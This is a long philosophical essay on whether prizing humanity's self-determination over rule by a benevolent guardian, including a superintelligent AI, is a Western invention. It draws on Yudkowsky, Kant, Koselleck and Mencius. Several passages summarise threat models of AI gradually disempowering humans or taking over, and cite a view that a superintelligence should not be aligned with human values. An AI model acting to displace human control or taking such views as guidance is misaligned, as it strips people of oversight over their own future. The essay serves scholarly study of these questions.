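# Cross-Cultural Variation in Valuing Humanity's Self-Determination

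## What is the ideal of humanity deciding its own future?

Writers on the long-term future use humanity's self-determination to mean that human beings decide the main course of their own future, including how many of them there will be, which institutions they will live under, and whether they will alter their own minds or leave the Earth. Many of these writers think this matters beyond its results, and that something is lost if a wise and kind ruler makes these decisions instead. Philosophers have long argued about benevolent kings, and the argument has widened because AI researchers now discuss machines that might rule everyone at once. Critics reply that valuing self-determination in this way is a habit of the modern West.

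Suppose two futures are equally good for the people in them. In both, people live long and healthy lives, love their friends and do work that absorbs them. In one, centuries of human argument, bargaining, voting and error shaped the large features of the world. In the other, a wise guardian arranged them. It asks people what they think and takes their answers seriously, but nobody chose it and nobody can remove it. If people sometimes feel humiliated by this, the comparison already includes that harm, and their lives are better in other ways that make up for it.

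Collective self-authorship means that humanity decides the main course of its own future. People who hold it as an ideal value this for its own sake, not only for its results, and think such a future is better than one under guardianship. Guardianship is rule by people or systems that are supposedly wiser and more virtuous than those they rule, and that may consult their subjects but do not let them decide. A good guardian governs well and listens, but the ruled did not choose the guardian and cannot remove it.

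The comparison shows whether people value humanity deciding its own future when all else is equal, but not how much they value it. People who agree on the comparison can differ greatly in how much they would give up for it.

People may also prefer the first future because they worry that the guardian could go bad and they would be unable to remove it. Even if they are told that this will never happen, it is hard to get them to believe it while they form their judgement. So a preference for the first future is, on its own, weaker evidence that they hold the ideal than it looks.

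### First-hand statements

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes almost the same comparison in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and population centres while humans live in comfort for about four hundred years. He asks whether readers would prefer to have the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom without the Minds. An imagined objector protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a necessary evil. This is a good answer, because anyone who calls the Minds a necessary evil has already granted that a world with the same benefits and no Minds would be better.

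His complaint, though, mixes a wish for human beings to remain "the main characters in the story of intelligent life" with a wish for them to decide what sort of galaxy to create. Collective self-authorship concerns only the second wish. A community living beside far greater minds that never interfered would be overshadowed but would still run its own affairs.

The wish to decide is plainer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if it knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He counts it as an advantage that "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god", and he rules out even a humane one. But he adds that such a god would be better than being dead, so he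 values humanity's survival above its self-determination.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival: "Humanity is currently in control of its own fate. We can choose our future." Ord describes a power that humanity has, but he does not say in these two sentences whether using it is good in itself or good because people would choose well.

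### Why the question is live

Until recently, the good guardian case was mostly a thought experiment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made it more realistic by arguing that humans could gradually lose influence through the ordinary adoption of AI, without a machine uprising.

Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do because people steer them. People do this openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the United States' GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't, and the systems stop needing people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent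 its citizens. Whoever gains economically can then buy influence over law and culture, which makes the gains harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off, perhaps through a basic income or owning capital, but their share of influence over the world shrinks. They compare the relative case to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work with modern tools while the cultures remain marginal within modern states.

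Kulveit and colleagues call the economic outcome in the relative case "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fall below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it had chosen. This objection comes close to valuing collective self-authorship. They describe the cultural outcome as not obviously bad in itself, but worry that people would be less able to check harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment. That worry is about results, and a good guardian would remove it.

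*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and one that a numerous and prosperous humanity could suffer. On this account, people can delegate to machines and still keep meaningful agency, as long as they can shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which machines act. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore these powers. Subjects of the good guardian can speak and even complain, but they cannot revise the arrangement, so they would lack meaningful agency however well they lived. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that deciding which forms of influence matter takes a value judgement.

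*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a stable end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power has moved to automated processes. For one person using a chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets a more lenient standard. Deferring to the chatbot is not disempowering in itself under this standard, and the relevant factors include whether it distorts the person's picture of reality or their value judgements. By that standard, people who knowingly followed an honest guardian might not be disempowered.

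Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, comes closest to the good guardian. He imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so much better than people do that deciding for oneself becomes irrational. He compares this to placing the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who cannot. Krook holds that no reward could compensate for this, citing the "happy slave" of pro-slavery propaganda in the American South, whose contentment, he argues, was never true happiness.

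This support creates a problem for his conclusion. If people under another's control cannot be truly happy, then life under the guardian is worse for them, and the two futures were never equally good. Krook would then have shown that guardianship harms people, which someone who does not value self-authorship could accept. To defend the ideal, he needs the harder claim that guardianship would be worse even if the happiness were real.

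None of this shows that such a future is coming. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussion has tried to establish that AI systems might seize vast power, and has neglected whether humans would lose power as a result. But the people building these systems now invoke the ideal. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*: "We must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future." Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and noted that the two did not name anyone to check whether laboratories keep to the limits they propose.

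### Four things that can vary

People who say that humanity should decide its own future may agree on less than they think. Versions of the ideal differ in who decides, what part they play, why it matters, and who would decide instead. Someone can hold firmly to the ideal in one of these respects and abandon it in another.

Self-determination can belong to a single person, a people, or humanity as a whole. Altman and Brockman list individual agency and humanity's control side by side, and Krook moves quickly from one to the other, but either can easily exist without the other. A guardian could settle the course of civilisation and still leave everyone free to choose a spouse, a trade and a religion, while a humanity that governed itself by majority vote could leave individuals very little freedom. The self-determination of a people, meaning one people governing itself free of outside rule,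 differs from both. A woman who fought to free her country from an empire may see no reason why it should share decisions with the rest of humanity.

Humanity is also an unusual decision-maker. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that it has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people and institutions. Control at this scale therefore means a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future humanity gets. A sceptic could object that if history has mostly been drift, a guardian would take over few decisions that humanity ever made. The best reply is that the capacity has value even when people use it badly or seldom. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, mentions anarchists who reject on principle any collective method of steering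 the future. They would reject both a guardian and collective self-authorship.

People can also play different roles in a decision. An author frames the options and chooses among them. A consenter accepts or refuses options that others framed, a person consulted gives an opinion that the ruler may set aside, and a beneficiary only receives the result. A voter who is happy for experts to draft every law, as long as the public can strike it down, wants consent and has little interest in authorship.

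Yudkowsky's own proposal, that an AI should act on humanity's volition, is a hard case. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B. The AI would give people what they would choose if they knew more. Yudkowsky thinks this keeps them in charge, particularly because direct voting would take over once they had grown wise enough. Someone who cares about authorship will object that Fred has decided nothing if another mind works out what he wants and hands it to him. Yudkowsky partly accepts this objection between humans, saying that if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, his decision should stand. He does not extend that rule to a machine powerful enough to grant a fatal wish. The disagreement is over whether it is enough for people's wishes to guide the outcome,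 or whether people must also make the choices themselves.

People disagree most sharply about why humanity's self-determination matters. A thing has final value if it is worth having for itself, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings. Someone who values elections only because they remove bad rulers gives them instrumental value, and should not object to a guardian who was certain to stay good. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", which Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes as a society with the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer itself towards a future as good as it could be. On this description, a society's ability to steer itself has instrumental value. Instrumental reasoning can also favour the guardian. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that human societies need something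 like the Minds, because people who want power for themselves have repeatedly brought down civilisations. Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, goes further and suggests aligning a superintelligence with impartial value, "not human value".

The last question is who would decide instead: a human ruler, Heaven or God, or a machine. Yudkowsky objects to all superior deciders. He makes the same complaint about the Minds and about Aslan, the Christ-like lion who wins the war in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, and he says that Christianity shares the flaw. A devout reader may think he is wrong to group them, since she can trust in providence, God's guidance of the world and its history towards an end, and still be appalled by a king or a computer in God's place. The line between machine rule and human rule is also blurry. MacAskill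 told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, that AI decision makers may come to run a growing share of society, and that a handful of companies now shape how those AIs use their discretion. Some people who say they object to rule by machines may really object to rule by those companies.

### The charge of parochialism

A critic might object that this ideal looks universal only to people who grew up in the modern West, as most of the writers quoted so far did. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they remark that the modern Western idea of individuality and freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures. But they are writing about individual freedom, and it does not follow that those cultures would have been indifferent to who governed them, still less to who governed humanity.

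The suspicion runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the ideal arose in modern Europe, out of particular religious and political quarrels. Whether it did is a question for historians, but its origin alone would prove little. The decimal numerals now used all over the world began in India, yet arithmetic applies to everyone. Origin weakens the case for a belief when people hold it only because of where they grew up and could offer an outsider no reason for it.

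Another question is who holds the ideal now. Surveys and experiments can help answer it if they test for the ideal itself, since a respondent in Lagos or Lyon who wants elections may want them only for their results. Grilo's doubts show that a Western upbringing doesn't guarantee that someone holds the ideal.

The remaining claim is about whether the ideal is parochial or stable on reflection. A conviction is parochial if people hold it only because of where and when they grew up, and not for reasons that people elsewhere could accept. It is stable on reflection if its holders would keep it after learning the relevant facts, meeting the best objections and making their views consistent. Popularity does not show that a conviction is stable. As Yudkowsky observes, slavery once seemed normal and harmless, yet few convictions have held up worse under examination. An ideal that began in one part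 of the world could in principle hold up much better, though it is hard to say what agreement between cultures would prove.

The charge may also be true of one version of the ideal but not another. A tradition that accepts a good emperor may still reject a foreign one, and a tradition that leaves history to God may insist that no human being take God's place. Showing that most of the world's thinkers never prized individual choice does not answer someone who only wants humanity, rather than a machine, to be in control.

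## Is the ideal a modern European invention?

The usual case for a European origin rests on a few famous texts: Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's Renaissance speech about human freedom, Giambattista Vico's remark that people made the civil world, Immanuel Kant's essay on universal history, and Karl Marx's line about people making their own history. An idea does develop across these texts, but Pico della Mirandola and Vico were less interested in humanity's future than their reputations suggest. Even a complete European history of the idea would not show that nobody elsewhere had reached the same idea or a similar one.

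### Self-making before Kant

In 1486 Pico della Mirandola, a young Italian count, wrote the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, a speech in which God explains to Adam why he has no fixed nature. God has set limits for every other creature, but Adam must set his own, "as though the maker and molder of thyself", and can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine. According to The New York Review of Books, textbooks on Western civilisation almost always cite the speech, often as a statement of the Renaissance image of man.

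Pico's speech is a poor precedent for collective self-authorship. His Adam stands for each soul deciding what to become, and Pico does not discuss how people together should arrange the world. He also doesn't think all the choices are equally good. He tells his listeners to disdain earthly things and hurry towards God, until "we shall no longer be ourselves" but one with our maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008), Pico never delivered the speech or gave it a title. His larger aim was to convince people that they could turn themselves into angels through magic and Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. Few people read the speech until historians after Kant took it up, so it probably did little to spread the idea that humanity makes itself. Its sources weren't purely European either. Pico opens with a saying of "Abdala the Saracen",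 and he wrote the speech to introduce 900 theses that drew on Muslim philosophers such as Ibn Rushd and Ibn Sina, on Maimonides, and on Kabbalists.

Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher born in 1668, comes closer, because his subject is society. He thought that a maker understands what he has made. *The New Science* argues that philosophers have wasted their effort on nature, which only God can know because God made it, and neglected "the world of nations", which people made and so can come to know.

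This is a claim about knowledge. Vico wanted to show that scholars could understand remote antiquity by studying the human mind, and he did not infer that people could now plan their future. He thought that every nation goes through the same rise, maturity, decline and fall. Harfield's *The Occasions of Community* finds that, throughout his main works, Vico held that humans do not cause society but "occasion" it. Philosophers of the period used that word for events through which a deeper cause, usually God, acts. In his view, people founded families and cities while pursuing narrow ends, and providence made something larger out of what they did.

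### Kant's double-edged argument

Kant extended the ideal from society to the whole species and its future. In his 1784 essay, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he begins by observing that human beings follow no agreed plan, and that most of what they do together looks like folly and childish malice. He asks whether a philosopher could still find a direction in human history, and answers in nine theses.

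Kant's first thesis is that a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop fully in the end. His second is that the human capacities that depend on reason develop fully only in the species, since reason needs trial, practice and instruction, and one life is too short. The third, which matters most here, is that nature has willed that man should produce by himself everything beyond "the mechanical ordering of his animal existence", and should enjoy no happiness or perfection except what he has created by his own reason. Kant's evidence is how little nature gave man, who got hands instead of horns, claws or fangs, and had to work out food, shelter, safety and even goodness of heart for himself. To Kant, it is as if nature "aimed more at his rational self-esteem than at his well-being", so that if man ever reached happiness he would have only himself to thank.

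Kant comes closer than any earlier writer in this tradition to giving humanity's self-authorship final value. If people would live equally well in two futures, a reader who accepts the third thesis should prefer the one that human beings made, and perhaps should prefer it even if people there were somewhat worse off. Kant also imagines shepherds living in perfect concord and mutual affection, and says that they would hardly have more worth than their sheep. This passage supports the ideal less than it seems to, because his complaint is that the shepherds' talents would lie undeveloped, and a good guardian could make sure that people developed theirs. Only his idea that people should have themselves to thank is an objection to having a guardian at all.

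That thought depends on a premise that few people now accept. Kant reasons that nature does nothing in vain, so if it gave human beings reason and free will, it meant them to live by what these produce. Someone who thinks reason evolved without a purpose cannot draw this inference. They may still share Kant's sense that happiness is worth more to those who have earned it, but they cannot support it with this premise.

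But the essay also describes progress that people do not choose. Kant says that people and nations pursue their own purposes and unknowingly advance a goal that they might not care for if they knew it. He attributes this to their "unsocial sociability". They need one another's company but cannot stand one another's opposition, and the resulting rivalry rouses them from laziness. Man wishes for concord, Kant writes, "but Nature knows better what is good for the race" and wills discord. He compares earlier generations to labourers who unintentionally work on a building that only the last generation will live in.

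Kant's Nature is thus a kind of guardian. Nobody chose it or can remove it, and it overrules what people want for the sake of what is good for them. In the final thesis, Kant says Providence is a better name for it. Unlike the good guardian, it gives people nothing ready-made, so everything they come to have is their own work. But people can make something without deciding to, and in Kant's account humanity has done so for most of history.

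How much this damages Kant as a source for the ideal depends on how one reads him, and Guyer (2012) points out in *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness* that Kant never clearly states in the essay why he is setting out his propositions. Kant calls the plan a "guiding thread" for writing history, which suggests a way of looking at events more than a power that controls them. He also says that our own intelligent action may hasten the happy time to come, and predicts that nations will eventually form a league whose united power follows decisions made under the laws of their united will. So one can read him as describing a species that nature uses at first but that gradually comes to direct its own history. This seems the better reading, but it leaves the awkward question of which people would do the directing. Kant remarks in passing that Europe "will probably give law, eventually, to all the others".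 Most of humanity would then receive its institutions from a small part of it, an arrangement that anti-colonial movements later fought in the name of self-determination.

The essay also contains a separate argument against guardians. Kant says that people need a master because they abuse their freedom, but the master must also be human and so needs a master too. He compares humanity to crooked wood, from which nothing perfectly straight can be built. This argument rests on mistrust of guardians, so it doesn't rule out a good one. Kant simply assumes that any master must come from the human species.

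### When people began to speak of making history

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought that Kant was writing just when people first came to see history as something they could make. In *Futures Past*, Koselleck dates this shift to around 1780, largely on the evidence of a change in vocabulary.

Before then, he argues, the German word *Geschichte* was a plural. It referred to many separate histories, such as those of an empire, a doctrine or France, which readers used as examples of what to do and what to avoid. Then writers began to use the word in the singular, for "history in general". When a scholar named Biester told Frederick the Great that he was occupied with history in this sense, the king paused and asked whether he meant *Historie*, the older word for accounts of the past. The new word soon absorbed the old one and came to mean both the course of events and people's understanding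 of it. In 1798 the philosopher Schelling wrote that man has history "not because he participates in it, but because he produces it".

Koselleck connects this to a change in what people expected. Until about the middle of the seventeenth century, Europeans thought nothing fundamentally new would happen before the Last Judgment, so a statesman could forecast by studying the past, as Machiavelli advised. Most people worked the land, expected their children to live as they had, and believed God sent wars. New science and technology, the discovery of distant peoples and finally the French Revolution broke the link between what people had experienced and what they could expect. "Progress" became a general concept only in the late eighteenth century, and Kant may have been the first to use the German word for it.

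This evidence is limited in two ways. First, Koselleck's study of the phrase "making history" uses only German sources, and people may have had the idea before they had the phrase. Vico had already said that people made the civil world, though this is consistent with Koselleck's thesis, because people can believe they made their world without believing they can plan it. The second limit matters more for the charge of parochialism. Koselleck compares Europeans after 1780 only with earlier Europeans. On his account, a Saxon peasant of 1600 had no more notion of humanity designing its future than anyone in China or Peru. If he is right, the idea is modern, but his comparison doesn't show that it is Western in any deeper sense, and the idea was also absent from the medieval West.

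The new way of speaking kept Kant's ambiguity. Adam Weishaupt, who led the Illuminati, a secret society in Bavaria, hoped to make the state unnecessary, and announced that history would bring this about sooner or later. Koselleck sees why this was attractive. A man who believes that history will fulfill his plan can push hard for it with a good conscience, because he is merely carrying out something larger than himself. People who claimed to be making history were often also disclaiming responsibility for it.

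Marx was more careful, writing in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that people make their own history but "do not make it as they please". He wrote that they act in circumstances handed down from the past, and that the tradition of dead generations weighs on their minds like a nightmare. He was explaining how the revolution of 1848 came to imitate that of 1789 and ended in another Bonaparte. His collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote in 1878 that only under socialism would people control the forces that had ruled them and make their history in full consciousness. Engels thus saw humanity's control of its own fate as something still to win, and people's lack of control so far as no reason against wanting it.

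Koselleck himself doubted that anyone would ever gain control over history. He argues that what people foresee, what they plan and what then happens always differ, and that if they ever coincided history would be over. His examples include Bismarck, who succeeded while insisting that he could not make history, and Hitler, who failed while believing that he could. The British helped bring about the changes that ended their empire, though no one made that outcome happen. Koselleck still holds people accountable for the histories they take part in. The ideal can survive this criticism only in a modest form, in which people make and revise the important decisions but the world need not turn out as they decided.

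### Providence under another name

In Koselleck's account, the Last Judgment once limited what people expected of the future, and the idea of progress removed that limit. Two German philosophers disagreed about what then happened to the Christian idea of history. Karl Löwith thought it survived in disguise. Löwith's *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* uses the example of Voltaire, whose history replaces the will of God with human will and reason, and providence with rational provision. Yet Voltaire's successors still expected history as a whole to reach a fulfilment, and Löwith holds that nobody would expect this without having inherited the Christian hope of judgment and salvation. Löwith's *Meaning in History* accordingly describes the modern view of the past as derived from Christianity but anti-Christian in its result.

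Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* that Löwith's account treats modern thought as a kind of stolen property. According to Torbidoni (2020), in *Una reevaluación del debate Löwith-Blumenberg en torno al surgimiento de la modernidad*, Löwith assumes that some definite content belonged to medieval Christianity and that modern thinkers wrongly took it over. Blumenberg proposes "reoccupation" instead. In his view, Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When its answer no longer convinced them, the question remained, and modern thinkers filled the vacant place with their own idea of progress.

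Blumenberg also argued that the idea arose in response to late medieval theologians, who had stressed God's absolute power so heavily that believers could no longer count on the world being ordered for their benefit. People had to rely on themselves instead, so they set about understanding and changing the world by their own efforts. Blumenberg called this self-assertion, and he saw it as a new answer to a real difficulty that did not need theology to justify it.

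Löwith's argument is weaker against collective self-authorship than against belief in progress, because someone can want humanity to decide its future while thinking that it will probably decide badly. Such a person doesn't need to believe in a promised fulfilment. Blumenberg describes something closer to the ideal, but his defence of it raises a problem that he didn't have to consider. If people took their future into their own hands because nobody trustworthy was looking after it, a good guardian would remove their reason for doing so. Self-assertion would have had only instrumental value, as a sensible response to an unreliable world. A defender can answer that people often come to value for itself what they first took up from need, as a man who learned to cook because he was poor may keep cooking when he is rich.

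Löwith and Blumenberg quarrelled over whether Europe came by its self-understanding honestly. Neither of them doubted that the story was a European one.

### Societies that remade themselves

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow doubted that the ideal is a modern European invention. According to The Raven's *An Archeology for a Better Future*, the core argument of their book *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) is that the present way of organising political life is neither desirable nor inevitable. They argue that for much of the past people deliberately experimented with their political arrangements.

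Some of Graeber and Wengrow's best examples are societies that changed their political system with the season. Among the Cheyenne and Lakota of the North American plains, certain men held full police powers during the bison hunt, including the power to whip offenders, and lost them when the hunt ended. People who lived under two kinds of government in one year could hardly think that either was inevitable. The two also discuss Teotihuacan, the ancient city in Mexico, whose inhabitants stopped building great pyramids around AD 300 and put their labour into good stone housing for most of the population. Graeber and Wengrow interpret this change as something like a political revolution. *David Graeber, The Dawn of Everything*, a review in Chicago Review by an archaeologist and a historian, treats the book as mainly about this early creativity and how three forms of domination later subverted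 it: control of violence, control of information, and personal charisma.

Most reviewers have paid more attention to the book's discussion of Kandiaronk, a statesman of the Wendat, the people the French called Huron. In 1703 the Baron de Lahontan, a French officer who had served in Canada, published dialogues with a Wendat called Adario. According to Crooked Timber's *The Dawn of Everything, Part 2* (2021), Adario criticises French manners, values and politics at length, and refuses to let his people become like the French because the French are not free. Graeber and Wengrow argue that Adario's arguments are largely Kandiaronk's. They also claim that this "Indigenous critique" influenced Montesquieu, Voltaire, Diderot and Rousseau, a line of influence that Commonweal's review lays out. If they are right, part of what Europeans regard as their own tradition of political freedom came from North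 America.

Historians have long assumed that Lahontan invented Adario's opinions. Richardson, in *The Indigenous Critique*, finds it contentious to attribute them to Kandiaronk, as Graeber and Wengrow do, but thinks their book important. The historian David A. Bell has made the sharpest objection, that putting a European's criticism of Europe into the mouth of an invented foreigner was a popular genre at the time. On this ground, Love of All Wisdom's *How to learn from indigenous North American philosophy* (2023) judges that Graeber and Wengrow were too quick to treat Adario's words as Kandiaronk's. Koselleck traces the use of the virtuous barbarian to criticise civilisation back to the Cynic philosophers of ancient Greece. In Commonplace's *As Deep as It Is Vast*, a roundtable of early-America scholars, Barbara Alice Mann and Gordon Sayre differ over how faithfully Adario represents Kandiaronk,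 and the introduction criticises Graeber and Wengrow for knowing far less about European and American intellectual history than about archaeology.

The genre makes Lahontan's text weak evidence, but it does not show that he made everything up, since a writer can put real conversations into a fashionable form. His account probably mixes fact and invention, in proportions nobody can now determine. The larger case does not depend on him, because it also rests on the plains societies, which changed their government twice a year.

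In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel criticises Graeber and Wengrow's larger case. He praises its global reach and its attention to the long ages before literate civilisation, but argues that it explains too much by people's ideas and choices, and so cannot account for the broad direction of human development. The objection bears on the word "deliberately", because if population, farming and war push societies in similar directions everywhere, people chose much less than Graeber and Wengrow suppose. The evidence for choice is also uneven. Observers could watch the plains police take up and lay down their powers. At Teotihuacan, archaeologists have the housing but no record of a debate, and a change of policy by a few rulers might have left the same walls.

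Even on a cautious view, though, some people outside Europe knew they could organize their societies differently and acted on that knowledge. Missé, in *Radical Enlightenment*, reads Graeber and Wengrow's book as refuting the idea that the desire for freedom is modern, and quotes its statement that the Indigenous critics were "keenly aware of alternative political possibilities". Graeber and Wengrow add that these critics mostly saw their own social orders as deliberate creations.

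None of this amounts to a theory that humanity is the author of its history. Kandiaronk, or Adario, speaks for the Wendat and wants them to go on living as they do, which is the self-determination of one people. The plains police served one camp for one season. People can decide things together without holding a doctrine about the species, and Kant held the doctrine while living under the king of Prussia with no vote. The idea of humanity as one community is ancient. The Stoics of Greece and Rome held that all people, free and enslaved, shared a single city with the gods. But they thought reason already governed that city, so its members had only to understand its laws.

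The combined idea of one humanity with an open future that it could shape by its own decisions looks modern and European. It may have needed particular conditions, such as knowledge of the whole globe and technology that visibly changed life within a generation, and the Europeans who met these conditions early were in many cases the ones imposing their rule on everybody else. The more local parts of the idea are much older and more widespread. A Wendat councillor who had never heard of universal history could have understood the objection to a ruler whom nobody chose and nobody can remove, and could have applied it to a ruler over all peoples once someone had described one to him. It is harder to say whether he would have objected to a ruler who was certain to govern well, because a council looks the same from outside whether its members meet to reach good decisions or because they value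 governing themselves.

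## Does Confucianism accept good rule without self-rule?

Confucian thinkers left a much fuller record of their reasons than the Wendat or the plains peoples did. For more than two thousand years they argued about what entitles a ruler to rule. Most agreed that he has to serve the people, but very few concluded that the people should therefore govern themselves. Of the major traditions, Confucianism is probably the most likely to welcome a good guardian.

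The argument starts with Mencius, a follower of Confucius who lived in the fourth century BCE, when rival states were fighting over what is now northern and central China. According to Eno's *Mencius* (2016), he began at about sixty to travel from court to court, looking for a king who would govern as he advised. The king of Qi gave him a high post, but Mencius resigned when he concluded that the king wanted his name only to justify a war. His followers compiled his conversations into a book, which scholars cite by book, half-book and chapter, so 5A5 is the fifth chapter in the first half of Book 5.

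### What rulers owe the people

Mencius inherited the idea that a ruler can lose the right to rule. After the Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty in about 1046 BCE, their leaders defended the conquest with the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven. They said that Heaven, their god, had taken the right to rule from the depraved Shang kings and given it to the Zhou. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Thought in Chinese Philosophy*, they claimed to know this from divination with oracle bones. The doctrine also meant that Heaven could abandon their descendants. By Mencius's time the Zhou king was a figurehead, and philosophers no longer used divination to learn what Heaven wanted.

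In 3A4 Mencius explains what rulers are for. He is arguing with a follower of a school that wanted rulers to grow their own food and regarded taxes as exploitation. Mencius replies that nobody can make everything he uses, and that governing takes all of a person's time. Some people work with their minds and others with their muscles, and those who work with their minds rule the rest. Rulers owe their subjects a great deal in return. In the days of the legendary king Yao, the ruler and his ministers drove off wild beasts, controlled the floods and taught people to farm. But Mencius says people who are fed and warmly clothed but untaught live almost like animals, so a minister also taught them what parents and children, rulers and subjects, husbands and wives, old and young, and friends owe one another.

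Mencius argues in 1A7 that a ruler should make sure people are fed before teaching them, because most people cannot keep a steady heart without a steady living. He says that a ruler who lets them sink into crime and then punishes them has trapped them.

Confucians call this doctrine minben, which means that the people are the basis of the state and that government exists for their good. Minben is not simply an incomplete form of democracy, because in 3A4 Mencius bases his case for keeping most people out of government on the duty to care for them. He thinks caring for everyone is such demanding work that people who spend their days farming cannot also do it.

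### Judging without governing

In *Mencius* 5A5, a disciple named Wan Zhang asks whether Yao gave the throne to his successor, Shun. Mencius says that Heaven gave it, because a sovereign cannot give the throne to anyone. When Wan Zhang asks whether Heaven issued instructions, Mencius answers that Heaven does not speak, but shows its will through a man's conduct and how affairs go under him (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project, *Wan Zhang I*). Yao had put Shun in charge of the sacrifices, which pleased the spirits, and of the government, under which the people lived at peace. This went on for twenty-eight years. When Yao died, Shun mourned for three years and then withdrew south of the river, away from Yao's son. The princes came to Shun's court anyway, people brought their lawsuits to him, and singers sang about him. He took the throne only after this. Mencius ends by quoting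 an older text: "Heaven sees according as my people see."

In this story Yao nominates the ruler, Heaven appoints him, and the people's actions show that the appointment is real. The ruler is there for the people's good, and their response is the test of whether he is the right one. Neither fact gives them the authority to choose him, just as patients don't write their own prescriptions, even though the treatment is for their health and how they feel is good evidence of whether it works.

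The philosopher Stephen Angle, on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, compares Mencius's people to thermometers, which register the quality of a government without making choices. This goes slightly too far. One commenter on the post objects that a good ruler in this period won partly because people moved to his territory, farmed it and fought for him, so they helped make him king as well as showing that he should be. The litigants who go to Shun instead of Yao's son also make a choice, but only between two judges, and they have no say in the law.

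Even that small choice gives less protection than it seems to. In 5A6 Wan Zhang asks why Yu, who followed Shun, was succeeded by his son rather than his worthiest minister. Mencius answers that the minister, Yi, had served for only seven years, so the people hardly knew him and went to the son instead. He then attributes the whole outcome to Heaven. But almost any settled succession could pass the test of whom the people go to, because people with lawsuits have to take them to somebody.

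In 1B7, Mencius says that a ruler should not promote, dismiss or execute an official on the word of his attendants or ministers. When all the people say the same thing, he should investigate, and act if he finds that they are right. Mencius adds that if an official is executed after this procedure, the people have killed him. So the people can prompt an investigation and share responsibility for the outcome, but the ruler judges the evidence and decides.

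In 7B14 Mencius ranks the people first, the altars to the gods of earth and grain second, and the ruler last. If the people make the proper sacrifices and floods and droughts still come, they should replace the altars. Rulers can be replaced for similar reasons. In 1B8 the king of Qi asks whether a minister may kill his king, referring to Zhou, the last Shang ruler. Mencius replies that a man who mutilates humaneness and righteousness is a mere fellow whom everyone has abandoned, and that he has heard of the killing of the fellow Zhou but not of the killing of a king. Politicians who appealed to "Asian values" in the 1990s emphasized Confucian deference to authority rather than this passage.

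Mencius never says in 1B8 that the people may remove a ruler. The man who killed Zhou was a feudal lord with an army. In 7A31 (English translation on IntraText), a disciple asks about Yi Yin, a minister who banished a young king for bad conduct and brought him back when he had reformed. Mencius says that a worthy minister may do this if he has Yi Yin's purpose, and that otherwise it is usurpation. Justin Tiwald, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses the weight Mencius gives to whether the person who takes over is properly designated for the task.

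Mencius applied the same ideas to a foreign people in the war that ended his career. The state of Yan had fallen into chaos over its succession, Qi invaded, and the king of Qi asked Mencius whether to annex it. In 1B10, Mencius tells him to annex Yan if its people would be pleased and to leave it alone if they would not. He says the people welcomed the invaders with food and drink because they hoped to escape their misery, and will turn elsewhere if it gets worse. After Qi's soldiers had killed and looted, Mencius told the king in 1B11 to send back the captives, leave Yan its treasures, consult its people, set up a ruler for them and then withdraw. This comes close to the self-determination of a people, but Mencius offers it as the remedy for an occupation that had gone wrong. Under 1B10, a foreign king could have kept Yan if its people had stayed content.

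### Huang Zongxi against the princes

Later rulers saw that some of this was dangerous. The founder of the Ming dynasty had an edition of the *Mencius* printed in 1394 with about 85 passages cut, including the one that ranks the ruler last. After the Ming fell to Manchu conquerors, the scholar Huang Zongxi, who had fought in the resistance, tried to explain what had gone so wrong. In *Waiting for the Dawn*, which he finished around 1663, he blamed princes in general, not only the bad ones.

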